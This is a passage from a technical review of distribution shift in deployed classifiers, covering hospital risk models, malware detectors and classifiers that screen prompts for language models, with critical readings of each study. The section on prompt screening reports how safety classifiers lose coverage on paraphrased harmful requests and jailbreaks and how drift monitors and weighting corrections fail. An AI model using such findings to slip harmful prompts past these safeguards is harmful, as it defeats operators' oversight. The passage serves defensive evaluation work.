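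Davis and colleagues also checked whether the repairs worked equally well for different groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained. The accuracy gap between women and men had grown in all three original models. Recalibration brought that gap almost back to its initial size for readmission, reduced it for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. Using whole-population results to choose when and how to update a model can therefore leave a smaller group with outdated predictions.

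### Retraining after an alarm without labels

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used an alarm that does not require patient outcomes. They studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a network that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The alarm compared the distribution of the network's outputs on new data with that on the source data, much like Lipton and colleagues' test for label shift.

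Some of the changes came from hospital routines. At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in the number of orders for two blood tests. Afterward, the model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above one who survived) fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage.

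Subasri and colleagues did need outcomes to update the network, and using outcomes from the previous 60 days gave the best results. They found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than never updating the network during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, they apparently tuned the alarm level and the amount of recent data on the same 18 months they used for evaluation, which would favour their method.

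The size of the benefit is uncertain. The article reports that AUROC was 0.44 higher with updating than without, which means the unchanged network's AUROC was at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Elsewhere in the article, the network's AUROC is between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups discussed. The 0.44 may be a misprint and is not a usable estimate of what retraining achieves.

### Coverage in hospitals that supplied no labels

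A model can be well calibrated on average and still offer no guarantee. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether prediction sets for death in hospital keep 90% coverage at new sites, using 106,488 intensive care records from 82 hospitals. In each of ten rounds, the training, calibration and test data came from different hospitals, so no threshold depended on labels from the test hospitals.

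The researchers computed separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. The resulting guarantee for both groups doesn't extend to a different hospital, so the researchers measured coverage there. With one common type of model, overall coverage was 89.5%, very close to the target, but coverage among patients who died was 16.1%.

Both figures are possible because fewer than 11% of the patients died. The sets must have contained the right answer for about 98% of survivors. If deaths rose to 20% of cases and coverage within each class stayed the same, overall coverage would fall to about 82%.

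Correcting the scores can also change who is covered. Coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3% when the group multiplied all predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated the thresholds, and fell to 2.4% when they divided the odds by four. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the ranking of patients did not change. A hospital that adjusts its scores for a new death rate should therefore recheck coverage within each class.

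Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%. But 63.7% of all patients then had prediction sets containing both "death" and "survival", so they got no usable prediction.

Pooling the test hospitals also made the results look better than they were at single sites. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target exactly. In the pooled data, separate thresholds brought the worse-covered of the two groups 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points closer to the target, depending on the model. Within individual hospitals, the benefit was smaller for all three models, and for one it became a slight loss that could have been due to chance.

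### Malware in date order

Malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection, which changes p(x|malware). A random split of old and new files hides this change because the training data then contain files related to the test files. *DRMD* (2025) lists three rules for a realistic test. Training files must be older than test files, all test files must come from the same time window, and the proportion of malware must match the real-world proportion. The last rule matters because precision depends on that proportion.

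The usual summary of such tests is the area under time (AUT). For a performance score Pₖ in each of N successive periods,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. *AsmRAG* (2026) gives scores for three detectors on files that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. The score is F1, and the last column applies the AUT formula to the four periods.

| Detector | Jun–Sep 2023 | Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | Feb–May 2024 | Jun–Dec 2024 | AUT |
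|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, based on file features | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| ResNeXt+, based on images of files | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| AsmRAG, based on similar program code | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.960 |

EMBER's F1 fell by 4.3 points and AsmRAG's by 1.7. The paper's explanation is that new malware often keeps the logic of older malware while its surface features change. This is plausible, but F1 also depends on class frequencies, so a change in the share of malware between periods could have caused some of the decline. AUT is an average over the periods, so it doesn't show how much worse a detector is at the end.

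*LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware, has one test set from 2016–2017 and another from 2018–2025. Four standard detectors did well on a random split, but their performance fell sharply as the time between training and test data grew.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that researchers generally don't know when a piece of malware was created. A file written in 2022 that first turns up in 2024 counts as new, which can make drift look slower than it is.

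### Retraining or rejecting malware detectors' answers

Operators need to know when to retrain a malware detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that drift detectors based on the error rate are of limited use for this, because the true labels usually arrive late.

*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) used a trigger that needs no labels. The study divided Android malware into batches by date and grouped similar files within each batch. It tracked the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer files are to their own group than to the nearest other group, and treated certain changes in it as a sign of drift.

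Classifiers retrained after these alarms were far more accurate than those never retrained, and generally within 1% of those retrained on a regular schedule. Retraining after alarms was also much more efficient than scheduled retraining because it took fewer rounds, though each round still required labelled files. The result supports using alarms to trigger retraining as a way to save work, but it does not limit the errors that can occur before the next alarm.

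An operator can reject files that no longer resemble the known classes instead of retraining the detector. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes Transcend and Transcendent, two systems that do this with conformal p-values. If a detector calls a file harmless, for example, these systems check how badly the file fits the harmless class compared with files already known to be harmless. If fewer than 5% of the known harmless files fit as badly, the systems withhold the detector's answer.

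If harmless software has not changed, this rule withholds at most about 5% of harmless files. It gives no guarantee for new malware, which may fit the harmless class well because its author designed it to. An error corrector's rejection guarantee would also fail here once the errors differ from the known ones.

*DRMD* trains one neural network, by trial and error, to decide when to classify a file, when to reject it and when to ask an analyst for a label. This approach suits a security team with limited time, but a policy learned from past rewards doesn't bound the future error rate.

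### Classifiers that screen prompts for language models

Operators of language models often run a separate classifier on users' prompts to block harmful requests. People find new ways to phrase such requests, and labels for live traffic are scarce. Leong (2026) tested monitoring and adjusted prediction sets for four of these classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a single-author preprint. The shifts were constructed. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), so the class mix usually changed along with the wording.

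The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold based on streams without a shift. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift.

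All 106 failures involved false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. No shift went entirely undetected. But a move from harmless to mostly harmful prompts should be easy to notice, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a rise in errors.

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also increased false alarms. When Leong mixed general requests with code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%. The classifier had wrongly scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test, so the increase on real traffic might be larger.

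### Importance weights that stop working in high dimensions

After an alarm, Leong tried to restore 90% coverage by giving more weight to calibration prompts that resembled the new ones. As in WATCH, the weights came from a second classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Leong used a logistic regression on the safety classifier's internal representation of each prompt. Each calibration prompt's weight was the estimated odds that it was new, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

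These representations consist of 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. A plane can separate 500 points in 768 dimensions in almost any way one likes, the same geometry that helped the early error correctors. For three of the four safety classifiers, the logistic regression separated old from new perfectly. Every calibration prompt then looked entirely unlike the new ones and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Since equal weights are the same as no weights, the correction did almost nothing. The results for paraphrased harmful prompts were:

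| Safety classifier | Effective number of calibration prompts, out of 300 | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46 | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 300 | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 300 | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 300 | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The effective number of cases is misleading here. It is at its maximum for the failed corrections, although operators usually treat a low value as the warning sign. The small gains in coverage are at least partly an artefact of the weighting. The 300 calibration prompts have a total weight of 30 and the new prompt has a fixed weight of 1, so the threshold must cover 0.9 × 31/30, or 93%, of the calibration weight instead of 90%.

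A control without shift supports the geometric explanation. Leong split old prompts at random and trained the logistic regression to tell the two halves apart. For Text-Moderation, it classified 94% of its training prompts correctly but did little better than chance on others, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. DeBERTa's representations have the same number of dimensions but showed no such collapse, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Leong did not run the control on Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

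Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, partly repaired the method. On known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not test whether this reduction also restores coverage for the other kinds of prompt.

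These gains are hard to interpret, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt was harmful. As with any new class, weighting the old cases gives no information about the new ones' scores. Any change that raised the threshold would have increased coverage, even if only by putting both labels into the set. Leong did not measure the size of the sets, so the repaired version may have abstained on many more prompts. The method's guarantee doesn't apply either, since the weights were estimates within fixed limits.

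None of the adaptations in the table below came with an error guarantee that remained valid after the change. The results are measured performance.

| Setting | Kind of change | Adaptation | Labels used after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLSbench*, 560 pairs of data sets | Mostly natural changes within classes, resampled frequencies | Class balancing and frequency correction | None | Often 2 to 10 points more accuracy under large frequency changes |
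| Davis and colleagues, surgery | Ten years of natural drift | Recalibration after alarms | Outcomes of recent operations | Calibration steady in three models, accuracy restored in one |
| *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* | Natural drift over several years | Weekly retraining | Outcomes of new visits | Calibration error of 3.1%, against 5.2% without updates |
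| Subasri and colleagues, seven hospitals | Changes in patients, blood tests and care | Retraining after alarms | Outcomes from the previous 60 days | Better than no updates, by an uncertain amount |
| You and colleagues, 82 hospitals | New hospitals | Separate thresholds for two patient groups | None | 89.5% coverage overall, 16.1% among patients who died |
| *AsmRAG*, Windows malware | Newer files over 18 months | None | None | EMBER's F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 |
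| Mishra and Stamp, Android malware | Newer files in dated batches | Retraining after alarms | Labels for each retraining | Generally within 1% of scheduled retraining |
| Leong, prompt screening | Constructed change in wording and class mix | Weighted prediction sets with 32 dimensions | None | Coverage up from 55.5% to 88.5% and from 69.0% to 89.5%, set sizes unknown |
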